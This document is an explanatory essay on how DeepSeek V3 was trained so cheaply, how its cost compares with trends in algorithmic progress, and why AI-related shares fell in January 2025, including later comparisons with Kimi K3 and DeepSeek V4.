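V3's pre-training used less than a tenth of the computing that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, until then the largest open-weight model, mainly because V3 uses about a tenth as many parameters for each token. V3 was far cheaper than the trend in AI efficiency predicted when compared with Llama, but roughly on trend when compared with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

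### Using a small part of a large model

V3 leaves most of its parameters unused when it processes a token, whereas a dense model such as Llama uses all of them. In each of 58 layers, a token passes through eight of 256 experts, plus one shared expert that handles every token. Across those layers, the experts a token passes through hold about 23 billion of the 37 billion active parameters. The remaining 14 billion are in attention and the other parts that all tokens use.

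V3 picks the eight experts by scoring them. It learns a list of numbers for each expert during training. For each token, it compares the token's list of numbers with each expert's list, which gives every expert a score between 0 and 1. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those from higher-scoring experts.

A dense model with 671 billion parameters would need 18 times as much calculation per token as V3. It would probably perform better than V3, so 18 exaggerates the saving. A fairer measure is how much more compute a dense model needs to perform as well as a mixture of experts. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, rely on earlier research to put this at about twice as much. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay whose author admits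 to having no experience of training language models, suggests perhaps three times as much for V3's more refined mixture of experts.

In mixture-of-experts models, a few experts can end up with most of the tokens. The other experts then learn little, and the chips holding them sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven load to the training objective. But this trains the model for two goals at once, and a strong penalty makes it worse at predicting text.

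DeepSeek instead relied mainly on giving each expert an adjustable bias, a number that V3 adds to the expert's score when choosing the top eight. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of each overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises the bias of each underloaded one by the same amount. An expert that scores 0.62 with a bias of −0.05 ranks below one that scores 0.60 with no bias. V3 uses the biases only to choose experts, and weights their outputs by the original scores.

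The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* compares the two approaches on a model with 229 billion parameters. With bias terms, the model solved 74.5% of the problems in a test of school mathematics, compared with 70.7% with the penalty, and 46.3% of a set of programming tasks, compared with 40.2%. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was slightly lower with bias terms, at 67.2% compared with 68.3%. Further experiments suggested that bias terms help because they even out the load only over a whole batch, while the usual penalty evens it out within each passage. With bias terms, a passage of mathematics can therefore draw heavily on a few specialized experts. In small models, a penalty applied over the whole batch worked just as well.

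### Faster arithmetic and less waiting

Two of V3's other methods leave the number of operations unchanged but let the chips get through them in fewer GPU-hours.

One reason is 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the H800's theoretical peak speed and halves the memory each number takes up, compared with 16-bit. However, 8 bits can represent at most 256 different values. Engineers normally rescale a whole grid of numbers to fit the largest into the available range, so a single extreme value squeezes all the others towards zero. DeepSeek rescaled small groups separately: 128 numbers at a time for the signals passing through the model, and blocks of 128 by 128 for the parameters. This limited the effect of an extreme value to its own group.

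Another problem, DeepSeek found, was that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it sums the results of 8-bit multiplications. In a test with sums of 4,096 terms, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek therefore moved the running total into a more precise format after every 128 terms. It tested the whole scheme by training two smaller models on about a trillion tokens, and their prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit training.

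The other method, DualPipe, reduces the time chips spend waiting. DeepSeek divided V3's layers into 16 consecutive groups on different chips, so text passes from one group to the next. It also spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers. Sending tokens between chips took about as long as the calculation itself, so DeepSeek used DualPipe to overlap the two.

DualPipe lets a chip calculate predictions for one piece of work while it sends or receives data for another, whose errors the software is already using to adjust the parameters. Work also enters the assembly line from both ends, which shortens the idle periods at the start and finish of each batch. DualPipe requires the cluster to hold two copies of the parameters. DeepSeek also sent each token to at most four servers and reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on every chip for handling traffic.

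### Multi-token prediction and latent attention

During training, V3 predicted the next token and, with an extra module, the one after it. This gets more feedback out of the same text, and DeepSeek suggested that it may also encourage the model to plan ahead. The module adds some computation during training, but developers can remove it afterwards or keep it to generate answers faster.

Multi-token prediction saves compute only indirectly, by producing a better model from a similar budget. In DeepSeek's test on a model with 229 billion parameters, it raised the score on programming tasks from 44.5% to 53.7% and the score on school mathematics from 72.3% to 74.0%. The MMLU score fell slightly, and the model barely improved at predicting ordinary text.

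Multi-head latent attention, the compressed form of attention that DeepSeek developed for V2, mainly reduces the cost of running the model. When a model writes an answer, each new token draws on all the earlier ones through two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values. The software stores these so that it doesn't have to recalculate them every time. The store grows with the length of the text, and the chips have to read through it for every token they produce.

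With ordinary attention, V3 would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer (128 attention heads, each with a key and a value of 128 numbers). V3 instead stores a compressed summary of 512 numbers plus 64 that record position, or 576 in all, and reconstructs the keys and values from them. For a text of 128,000 tokens, at two bytes per number, this takes about 9 gigabytes, compared with about 510 for ordinary attention. Llama 3.1 405B, which saves memory in a simpler way by sharing keys and values between heads, needs 66 gigabytes.

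Latent attention did little to reduce the GPU-hours needed to train V3, although Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, lists it among the reasons why training took so few. In training, the software processes all the tokens in a passage together, so it has no store to carry from one token to the next. A related compression does save some memory during training, but latent attention matters much more for the price of using V3.

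### The comparison with Llama 3.1

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, five months before V3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, the company chose a dense design over a mixture of experts to keep training as stable as possible. The rule of six operations per active parameter per token estimates training compute for both designs, and *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies it the same way.

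| | Llama 3.1 405B | V3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 1.05 |
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 11.5 |
| GPU-hours | 30.84 million | 2.788 million | 11.1 |

If DeepSeek had trained V3 on as many tokens as Llama, Llama would still have used 10.9 times as much compute, so almost all of the gap comes from V3's smaller number of active parameters. At $2 per GPU-hour, Llama's training would have cost $62 million, based on the GPU-hours in Meta's model card, which appears on Microsoft Azure's page *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*.

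Dividing the pre-training operations by the GPU-hours gives almost the same average speed for both models, about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, even though Meta used slower 16-bit arithmetic. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta's chips ran at 380 to 430 trillion operations per second while they were working. Interruptions and later training stages probably account for Meta's lower average.

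DeepSeek's engineering brought V3's training up to the speed of a dense model on better-connected chips. Without it, V3 would have lost much of the advantage of having fewer active parameters. With the simple 16-bit setup that Nvidia tested, V3's pre-training would have needed 4.8 million GPU-hours, and the elevenfold gap with Llama would have shrunk to a little over sixfold. Such savings eventually run out. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that a chip cannot run at more than 100% of its peak and that a number cannot be stored in less than one bit.

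The small number of active parameters explains why V3 needed so little computing, but not how it could still match Llama. In DeepSeek's tests before post-training, V3 scored 64.4% against Llama's 52.8% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU multiple-choice exam, and 61.6% against 49.0% on competition mathematics. If using a mixture of experts cuts the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two or three, other improvements must account for a further factor of roughly four to six.

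Training data is a likely source of V3's lead over Llama. DeepSeek had increased the share of mathematics and programming in V3's training text, and the lead was large in those subjects. But Llama was very slightly better at predicting the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, so V3 had probably gained more on the skills that benchmarks test than on language in general.

Llama was also easy to beat on efficiency. In the same tests, Qwen2.5 72B, a dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba, outscored it in competition mathematics and on both multiple-choice exams with less than a fifth of the parameters. Alibaba would have had to train that model on about 88 trillion tokens to use as much compute as Meta had. Llama did clearly better on factual knowledge, answering 82.7% of a set of trivia questions correctly, compared with Qwen's 71.9%.

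### Was V3 on trend?

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress in early 2025 came from Epoch AI researchers who had compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, as summarized in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 each year (interval 1.8 to 6.3), which people usually round to three.

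In his January 2025 essay, Amodei guessed that the yearly improvement was about four times. A 2020 paper from his team had suggested only 1.68 times, but he thought progress had sped up and noted that the old figure left out better hardware and more efficient use of it. If his guess includes hardware, it nearly matches the estimate of three times a year, because *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts the yearly improvement in computing per dollar at about 1.3 times, and 3 × 1.3 is 3.9.

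V3 was well ahead of the trend when compared with Llama 3.1, which was released five months earlier. If better methods reduce the compute needed by three to four times a year, V3 should have used 1.6 to 1.8 times less than Llama 3.1. It used 11.5 times less, which the trend alone could explain only if methods had improved about 350-fold a year. The two training runs may have been further apart than the release dates suggest, but even a full year between them would explain only a three- or fourfold reduction.

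Amodei compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and came to the opposite view. In January 2025 he disclosed that Sonnet had been trained 9 to 12 months earlier for "a few $10M's". If costs fell fourfold a year, an equally good model should have been three to four times cheaper by then. But Amodei considered V3 weaker than Sonnet, by about as much as if it had been trained with half the compute. That doubles the expected saving, so V3 could cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet and still be on trend.

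If "a few" tens of millions means $20–50 million, an eighth of Sonnet's cost is $2.5–6.3 million. V3's $5.6 million is towards the top of that range, and Amodei concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

Amodei's dates are slightly too favorable to this conclusion. He measured the trend up to January 2025, although he put V3's training in November and December 2024 and described the American models as 7 to 10 months older. He later told ChinaTalk the gap was half a year to a year. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 over 7 to 10 months, or 4.5 to 6.3 after doubling to adjust for quality. V3 would then be exactly on trend if Sonnet had cost $25–35 million, which is a natural reading of "a few $10M's".

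The doubling for quality is harder to check. Amodei called it generous to V3, but he heads a competitor and had reason to see V3's weaknesses. In DeepSeek's tests, Sonnet resolved 50.8% of a set of real software problems to V3's 42.0% and led on graduate-level science questions by 65.0% to 59.1%. V3 led by 39.2% to 16.0% on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. A reader who considers the models equal would drop the doubling, and V3 would then beat the trend if Sonnet cost more than $18 million. Anyone who cares mainly about practical programming might instead adjust by a factor larger than two. We also can't know whether Amodei's figure for Sonnet covers the same items as DeepSeek's for V3.

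The comparison with GPT-4 gives a result in between. GPT-4 cost about 14 times as much as V3 on the like-for-like estimate. V3 was released 21 months later, and if costs fall by a factor of three or four a year, they should fall by a factor of about 7 or 11 over that period. V3 was also the better model, so it was moderately ahead of the trend.

### The dispute over how fast methods improve

All these comparisons assume that methods improve at the same steady rate for everyone. Researchers seriously challenged that assumption in 2025 and 2026.

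Epoch AI's estimate implied that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of this improvement by removing innovations from a small model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. The gains they could measure this way came to less than 10-fold in total. Multiplying the innovations' separate effects gave a 21.7-fold gain, which overstated their combined effect of 7.9-fold.

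They then compared two types of network at increasing amounts of compute. The LSTM is an older type that reads text one token at a time, and the Transformer is the type used in V3, Llama and nearly all other current language models. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. Extending the curves to a typical compute budget for 2023 gave a 352-fold difference.

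In 2022, developers corrected how they balance model size against the amount of training text, which contributed a factor of 3.7 at that scale. All the other innovations together contributed a factor of 2.6. The total gain is about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Most of that gain is available only to developers with a lot of compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that at very small scales, a decade of better methods may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the gain from better chips.

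If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a yearly rate is a poor way to judge V3. Both V3 and Llama are Transformers from after the 2022 correction, so neither of the two big gains can explain the difference between them. The mixture of experts accounts for a factor of two and, by Gundlach and colleagues' rough estimate, better data accounts for up to three. Together they make at most a factor of six, about half of the 11.5-fold difference. A developer also gains the factor of two only once, when it switches to a mixture of experts, rather than every year.

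Josephson's team had reached a similar conclusion with a small version of GPT-2, a 2019 model. Improvements that worked at any scale cut the compute they needed by a factor of about 3.5, while published estimates for improvements that need large scale ranged from 10 to 50. Josephson placed V3's most important methods in the second group, which would make them most useful to companies with larger budgets than DeepSeek's. However, his team did not test a mixture of experts, and Gundlach and colleagues treated its benefit as constant. Either way, V3 used little compute only by the standards of the leading companies, since it used about 250 times the amount that Gundlach and colleagues took as typical of 2023.

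*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but offers another possible explanation, that researchers found methods that suit large scale because they were working towards it. By the same logic, a company short of chips might find methods that suit a shortage, and V3's careful handling of slow links looks like an example. However, Amodei denied that export controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations.

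In 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who had worked on the original estimate, responded to these results in the organization's newsletter. He accepted that scale matters but objected that Gundlach and colleagues had extrapolated from small-scale experiments across five orders of magnitude. His own best guess was a faster rate than before, about 10 times a year including post-training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

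Ho used V3 to show how strange such rates are. V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, and a tenfold gain in efficiency each year over that period implies a millionfold gain overall, yet the two designs do not look that different. He thought that better data supplied a large part of the gain. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han supported this view in their September 2026 article *pretraining progress is mostly data*. They compared the gains since GPT-2 from better models and from better training text, and found that most came from the text, though they warned against concluding that work on models had mattered little. If the same holds for V3, DeepSeek's choice of training data, which it described only briefly, may have contributed more than the methods it described in detail.

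Other researchers instead measure how quickly later developers catch up with an existing capability. These estimates are higher, partly because later developers can learn from the answers of existing models. Ho's survey includes one with a median of 16 times a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on government control of advanced AI, gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year for current estimates in general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a more cautious estimate of 2 to 6 times a year.

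The next table applies these rates to V3. The last column assumes that V3 was trained 7 to 10 months after Sonnet and keeps Amodei's doubling for quality.

| Rate per year | Source | Predicted saving compared with Llama | Sonnet cost that would put V3 on trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Epoch AI's original estimate | 1.6 times | $21–28 million |
| 4 times | Amodei | 1.8 times | $25–35 million |
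| 10 times | Ho's best guess | 2.6 times | $43–76 million |
| 16 times | Median catch-up estimate in Ho's survey | 3.2 times | $56–112 million |
| 60 times | Top of the range in *The Closing Window* | 5.5 times | $122–338 million |

If the trend is 10 times a year or more, V3 was probably more expensive than predicted, since "a few $10M's" is unlikely to mean as much as $100 million. But these faster rates may be too strict a standard for V3, because they partly reflect the arrival of reasoning models, and V3 was not one.

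*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that Amodei's rate of four times a year is implausibly high, since it would mean a 16,000-fold gain over the seven years or more that he has worked on Transformers. It suggests that he may count some improvements twice. For instance, when a company buys more chips, its engineers have to work hard just to keep them all busy. Counting that work as an improvement in methods, on top of the extra chips, exaggerates progress. DualPipe is partly work of this kind, since it kept V3's chips about as busy as Llama's.

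Even the highest rate in the table falls well short of the 11.5-fold gap with Llama. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) suggests a simpler explanation: developers differ widely at any given time. It attributes a gain of only 7.5 times to improvements shared across the industry over the period it covers, but differences between developers' own methods could change the compute needed for a given capability by up to 61 times. The gap between DeepSeek and Meta is well within that range.

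## Why did technology shares fall in January 2025?

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, cutting the company's market value by about $589 billion. According to The Edge Singapore, that was the largest one-day loss in US stock market history. The previous record was about $279 billion, which Nvidia also lost, in September 2024. Investors seem to have feared that AI developers would buy fewer chips than planned. V3's training cost contributed to that fear, but Nvidia's share price depends on so many other things that the fall is weak evidence of how much investors expected training runs to cost.

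### Which shares fell and which rose

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 1.5%, and the Nasdaq Composite, which contains more technology companies, fell by 3.1%. *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, a Reuters report in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, used a different data provider and put Nvidia's loss at $593 billion. *DeepSeek turns tech, Wall Street upside down* (2025), another Reuters report, in The Express Tribune, estimated that chip, power and infrastructure companies exposed to AI had together lost more than $1 trillion.

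| Company | Connection to AI | Change on 27 January |
|---|---|---|
| Vistra | Sells electricity | −28% |
| GE Vernova | Makes power equipment | −21.5% |
| Constellation Energy | Sells electricity | −20.8% |
| Marvell | Designs chips | −19.1% |
| Broadcom | Designs chips | −17.4% |
| Nvidia | Designs chips | −17.0% |
| ASML | Makes chipmaking machines | −7% |
| Alphabet | Buys chips, develops models | −4.2% |
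| Microsoft | Buys chips, part-owns OpenAI | −2.1% |
| Amazon | Buys chips, part-owns Anthropic | +0.2% |
| Meta | Buys chips, gives its models away | +1.9% |

*AI Stock Rout* (Hansen and Alpert, 2025), an article for the investment research firm Morningstar, reports that shares in some electricity producers also fell. Investors had bid them up because data centres use so much power. Utilities had returned roughly 40% over the previous year, compared with about 27% for the American market. But Duke Energy and Southern, two other large utilities, rose that day, so investors weren't selling the whole industry.

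Shares in Amazon and Meta held up although both companies were spending billions on AI. If a developer needs fewer chips, Nvidia loses a sale and the developer saves money. Investors would have had reason to sell shares in both developers and suppliers if they thought AI itself had become less valuable, but they mostly sold the suppliers. Fortune (2025) reported the next day that Wall Street considered DeepSeek's efficient methods good news for the largest technology companies.

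This explanation fits Microsoft and Alphabet less well, because they also bought huge quantities of chips and their shares fell. They may have fallen because both companies had more to lose from a cheap rival model, Alphabet through its own Gemini models and Microsoft through OpenAI. Meta, by contrast, already gave away its Llama models and earned its money from advertising. But Amazon's shares barely moved, even though it had a stake in Anthropic.

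### Why the reaction took a month

The shares fell a month after V3's cost became public and a week after R1 did, although share prices are supposed to reflect public information quickly. AI shares had even risen sharply on 22 January, after President Donald Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure.

That same day, the Bloomberg podcaster Joe Weisenthal asked on X whether anyone was changing how they valued AI companies or their suppliers, given what DeepSeek had apparently done on a small budget. *DeepSeek Flew Under the Radar*, an article in the newsletter Surface Area, describes how specialists debated the cost and methods on social media for the rest of the week while most of the financial press ignored the story.

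No new cost figure came out between 20 and 27 January, but more people came to believe the existing one and to think it mattered. Users tried R1 and found it was good. On Saturday 25 January, the analyst Jeffrey Emanuel published a 12,000-word case for betting against Nvidia, in which DeepSeek was one of several threats. The next day, DeepSeek's app apparently reached first place in Apple's App Store, according to *What crash?* (Liu, 2025). By then, many people on social media expected Nvidia to fall on Monday. Investors who expected others to sell had a reason to sell first, regardless of the cost of training.

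Many reports that reached investors on Monday made the cost figure seem more dramatic than it was. *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025), an AFP article in Fortune, presented $5.6 million as the cost of developing the model and compared it with the billions that American companies had put into AI. SemiAnalysis did not publish its much larger estimates of DeepSeek's spending until that Friday.

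Some of the selling may have started before the weekend. By Friday evening, most technology shares had lost their gains from the Stargate announcement, according to a note from the research firm Gavekal republished by Mauldin Economics (2025).

The week's delay has also raised doubts that DeepSeek caused the fall. *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, suggests that someone had tipped off traders about Trump's plan for tariffs on chips from Taiwan, where Nvidia's are made. Trump announced the plan later that Monday, and the shares did not fall again. The theory is unproven, as the article acknowledges, and other companies' share prices count against it. Apple also relies on chips from Taiwan, but its shares rose by 3.3%. A tariff on chips also doesn't easily explain why shares in Vistra, a power company, fell more than Nvidia's.

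### The comparison with Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that came close to the best American models. In October 2026 Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared the market's reaction to Kimi K3 with its earlier reaction to DeepSeek.

Taboga measured the change in closing prices from 24 to 27 January 2025 and from 15 to 17 July 2026. The first period covers only Monday's trading, because 24 January was a Friday, and the second covers two trading days.

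| | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (Philadelphia chip index) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | Not yet listed | −17.1% |
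| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not yet listed | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount in January 2025 and July 2026. Chipmakers' shares fell most in January 2025, while in July 2026 the biggest falls were at MiniMax and Z.ai, which compete directly with Moonshot.

Taboga's explanation is based on the two models' prices. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable model, o1-preview. This price gap suggested a much cheaper way to produce AI, and so less demand for chips. Moonshot charged $15 for Kimi K3, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But Kimi K3 used unusually many tokens per answer, so running a standard set of tests on it cost only 29% less than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Taboga therefore interprets Kimi K3 as news of another competitor at roughly the existing price.

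The falls in MiniMax's and Z.ai's share prices are the best evidence for this interpretation. Z.ai had offered the highest-scoring open-weight model until Kimi K3 appeared. Alibaba and Tencent also develop open-weight models, but they have other large businesses, and their shares hardly moved.

The evidence on chipmakers is less clear. Ji and Pedone reported in July 2026, in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, that Kimi K3's release had added to an existing fall in chip shares, as investors considered how Moonshot had achieved its results with less compute than American companies. Some investors may therefore have drawn the same conclusion about chip demand as they had from R1.

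Taboga warns that these are unadjusted returns and do not measure what either model caused. Companies were reporting their earnings during both windows. In January 2025, Trump threatened tariffs on Colombia, and interest-rate decisions were approaching in the United States and Europe. In July 2026, investors were revaluing chip companies generally, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. Such events could have made the falls larger or smaller, so the figures in the table are not even upper limits on the models' effects.

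A more formal study would subtract the change expected from the overall market's movement. If Nvidia's shares normally move twice as far as the S&P 500, a 1.5% fall in the index would imply a 3% fall in Nvidia, leaving 14 percentage points unexplained in January 2025 but only 1.6 in July 2026. This adjustment is crude, partly because Nvidia is a large part of the index, but it suggests that the January fall was exceptional and the July one may not have been.

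### The muted reaction to V4

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model on 24 April 2026. Nvidia's shares rose by more than 4% that day, and the company's market value passed $5 trillion (Weijin, *DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Fortune (2026) found that the largest effects so far had been on other Chinese companies.

Weijin writes that when handling a million tokens of text, the larger version of V4 needed only 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor. If investors had still believed that efficiency reduces demand for chips, they would have had a reason to sell Nvidia shares.

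Investors may have changed their minds about that, or V4 may not have surprised them. Baptista, reporting for Reuters three days after the release, quoted analysts who favored the second explanation because they thought share prices already allowed for cheap Chinese models and new competitors. V4 also ranked among the leading open-weight models without clearly beating them, whereas R1 had seemed to put DeepSeek well ahead of its Chinese rivals. Share prices respond to the difference between news and expectations, so a calm day cannot show which explanation is right.

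### What Nvidia's share price measures

A share is worth what investors expect the company to earn in the future, with distant profits counting for less than near ones. If profits grow at a steady rate, the standard formula is:

company value = next year's profit ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

The discount rate is the yearly return that investors require. It rises with interest rates and with the risk they see in the company. A company that will earn $100 billion next year, with a discount rate of 9% and long-term growth of 6%, is worth $100 billion ÷ (9% − 6%), or about $3.3 trillion, which is close to Nvidia's value before the fall. If investors lower their growth forecast from 6% to 5.4%, the company's value falls 17%, to about $2.8 trillion. Raising the discount rate from 9% to 9.6% has the same effect. In the week of the fall, Axios' *The new AI trade emerging after DeepSeek shock*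 (2025) noted that small changes to these two rates could easily remove a trillion dollars from Nvidia's value.

Profit margins matter just as much. If a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000, the maker earns $30,000. If competition forces the price down to $35,000, profit falls by 17% even if customers buy just as many chips. Emanuel's essay was largely about this danger. Amazon, Apple and OpenAI were all investing in chips that could compete with Nvidia's, and DeepSeek had shown how much a newcomer could achieve.

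Training is also only one use for the chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that final training runs accounted for only about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. Making those runs cheaper would have saved OpenAI at most that share if its other spending had stayed the same. Cheaper training methods would also make experiments cheaper, so the total saving could be larger.

R1 could even have increased demand for chips, because reasoning models use many more tokens per answer. Nvidia made this argument around the time of the fall, in a statement printed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. The company said that running models requires large numbers of its chips and that models improve when they do more calculation while answering. An investor who accepted this could expect training costs to collapse and still buy Nvidia shares.

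Trade policy later pushed the shares lower than the DeepSeek news had. On 7 April 2025, days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, they touched $86.62 (Fast Company, 2025), 27% below their closing price on the day of the DeepSeek fall.

### Was the fall a mistake?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said investors had wrongly imagined AI as pre-training followed by use, and had overlooked the large amount of compute that goes into post-training (Nolan, 2025, *Jensen Huang says investors got it wrong over DeepSeek stock selloff*). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the fall a "massive overreaction" a year later. Both men lead companies that benefit when investors believe in heavy spending on AI. But Huang was right that pre-training is only part of the demand for compute, and the spending cuts that investors had feared did not follow.

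Four days after the fall, Axios instead described it as a measured change in where investors expected AI profits to go. Nvidia's shareholders had expected very high margins to last more or less indefinitely, and DeepSeek gave them a reason to reconsider. Meta's shares rose 6.1% over the same week, which would be unusual in a general panic about AI.

Morningstar's valuation suggests that each side was partly right. Its analysts valued an Nvidia share at $130 both before and after the fall. The price fell from just under $143 on the Friday to about $118.50 at Monday's close, so by their estimate the shares went from 10% overpriced to 9% underpriced. On that view, roughly half of the fall was a correction and half an overreaction. This is only one firm's opinion, and its analysts did not expect the leading AI companies to pause their plans.

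Later events also cannot show whether the fall was justified. Suppose investors on 27 January saw a one-in-three chance that cheap training would halve Nvidia's value, and otherwise expected no change. A fall of about 17% would have been right. If the bad outcome then didn't happen, the shares would recover and the fall would look foolish, even though investors had judged the odds correctly.

Nvidia's shares recovered quickly at first, regaining part of the loss the next day. On 18 February they briefly traded above $143, higher than before the fall, according to The Japan Times (2025), which declared the panic over. They then fell again, and tariffs pushed them far lower in April. Stocknear's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)* (2025) lists a closing price of $142.63 on 9 June, back at the level of late January. Leswing's *Nvidia shares hit record* reports that they closed at $154.31 on 25 June,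 passing the record of $149.43 set on 6 January.

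## Does cheap training undermine forecasts of ever-costlier runs?

Nvidia's recovery did not settle whether V3 had undermined forecasts of billion-dollar training runs. Sceptics of those forecasts make two arguments. The first, that leading developers can now reach their goals with less compute, is weak because those developers keep raising their goals. The second is that followers copy new models so quickly and cheaply that leaders cannot earn back the cost of larger runs. That could happen, but it depends less on V3's cost than on how long customers will pay extra for the best model.

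### If leaders can reach their goals with less

Jeffrey Emanuel made the first argument in "The Short Case for Nvidia Stock", published two days before the fall. Simon Willison recommended the essay on the day of the fall, in *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia* (2025), as the work of someone who knew both computing and investment. Emanuel accepted an estimate circulating online that DeepSeek's training was about 45 times as efficient as that of other leading models, roughly four times the gap between V3 and Llama 3.1. He concluded that the industry had been "massively overprovisioning compute resources", a line that *Did everyone forget about DeepSeek?* (2026) later quoted. He suggested that, on a naive view, demand for compute should be divided by perhaps 25 or 30.

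An appealing argument for expecting lower spending is that DeepSeek published its methods, so every leading developer could adopt them. A company that had planned a $1 billion run could then train the same model for about $33 million, and its shareholders might reasonably ask why it should spend the rest.

In his January 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that developers put all their efficiency gains into smarter models, limited only by how much money they have. Liu collected analysts' remarks from the days after the fall and complained that nearly all of them assumed a fixed amount of work for AI to do.

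Amodei had an interest in saying so, but the record before V3 supports him. Methods were becoming roughly three times as efficient each year, which could have let developers spend less, but the cost of the largest runs still grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. Epoch AI's forecast extends a trend that already includes rapid gains in efficiency, so another gain of the usual size is no reason to lower the forecast.

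An unusually large efficiency gain might undermine the forecasts. But if Emanuel's factor of 30 were right, and leading developers cut their spending by that factor once, costs growing 2.4 times a year would return to their old level in just under four years. Epoch's billion-dollar run would then arrive near the end of 2030 instead of the start of 2027. Emanuel anticipated this reply and saw some truth in it. His main point was that Nvidia's share price left no room for even a modest disappointment, which can be true even if the forecasts of training costs are right.

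### What efficiency does for rich and poor developers

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), published a year before V3, distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given performance because it takes less money. The performance effect is that developers get higher performance for the same money, including those with the most to spend.

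Some illustrative numbers in Amodei's essay show both effects at once. He imagined that a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points, so a method that doubles efficiency adds about six points at every budget:

| Budget | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after efficiency doubles |
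|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 34% | 40% |
| $10 million | 40% | 46% |
| $100 million | 60% | 66% |

The access effect lets a developer with $5 million match what used to take $10 million. With the performance effect, a developer with $100 million rises to 66% and stays 20 points ahead of one with $10 million. People who concluded from V3 that large budgets had become pointless considered only the access effect.

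Some methods even save proportionally more compute in larger training runs, which favors developers with more money. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Josephson's group, re-examined the translation experiments that introduced the Transformer in 2017. The smaller Transformer needed about 1/23 of the compute of the best comparable older model, and the larger one needed about 1/50 of the compute of an older system with similar results.

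The performance effect preserves the leader's advantage in performance, but its lead in time gets shorter as methods improve faster. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget reaches the leader's present level once efficiency has risen tenfold, although the leader has moved ahead by then. If budgets stay fixed, that takes about 20 months at Amodei's rate of four times a year, and only 12 months at ten times a year.

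Pilz and colleagues also first assumed that developers can use only the models they train themselves, then discussed what happens when leaders release theirs. DeepSeek gave away V3's weights. Once a single follower catches up and releases its model's weights, everyone can use the model, including companies that could never have trained one like it.

### If followers copy too cheaply

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, made the argument about copying in February 2025. He based it on Amodei's defence that V3's cost was about what the usual trend predicted. If so, Lovely reasoned, American companies had probably already reached similar efficiency and had been earning healthy profit margins. If DeepSeek forced them to cut prices, their profits would fall because their costs would not drop to match.

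Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling.
2. Followers therefore match each new model soon after its release.
3. Competition then pushes prices down, so leaders earn too little from each model to cover its cost.
4. Investors stop paying for larger runs.

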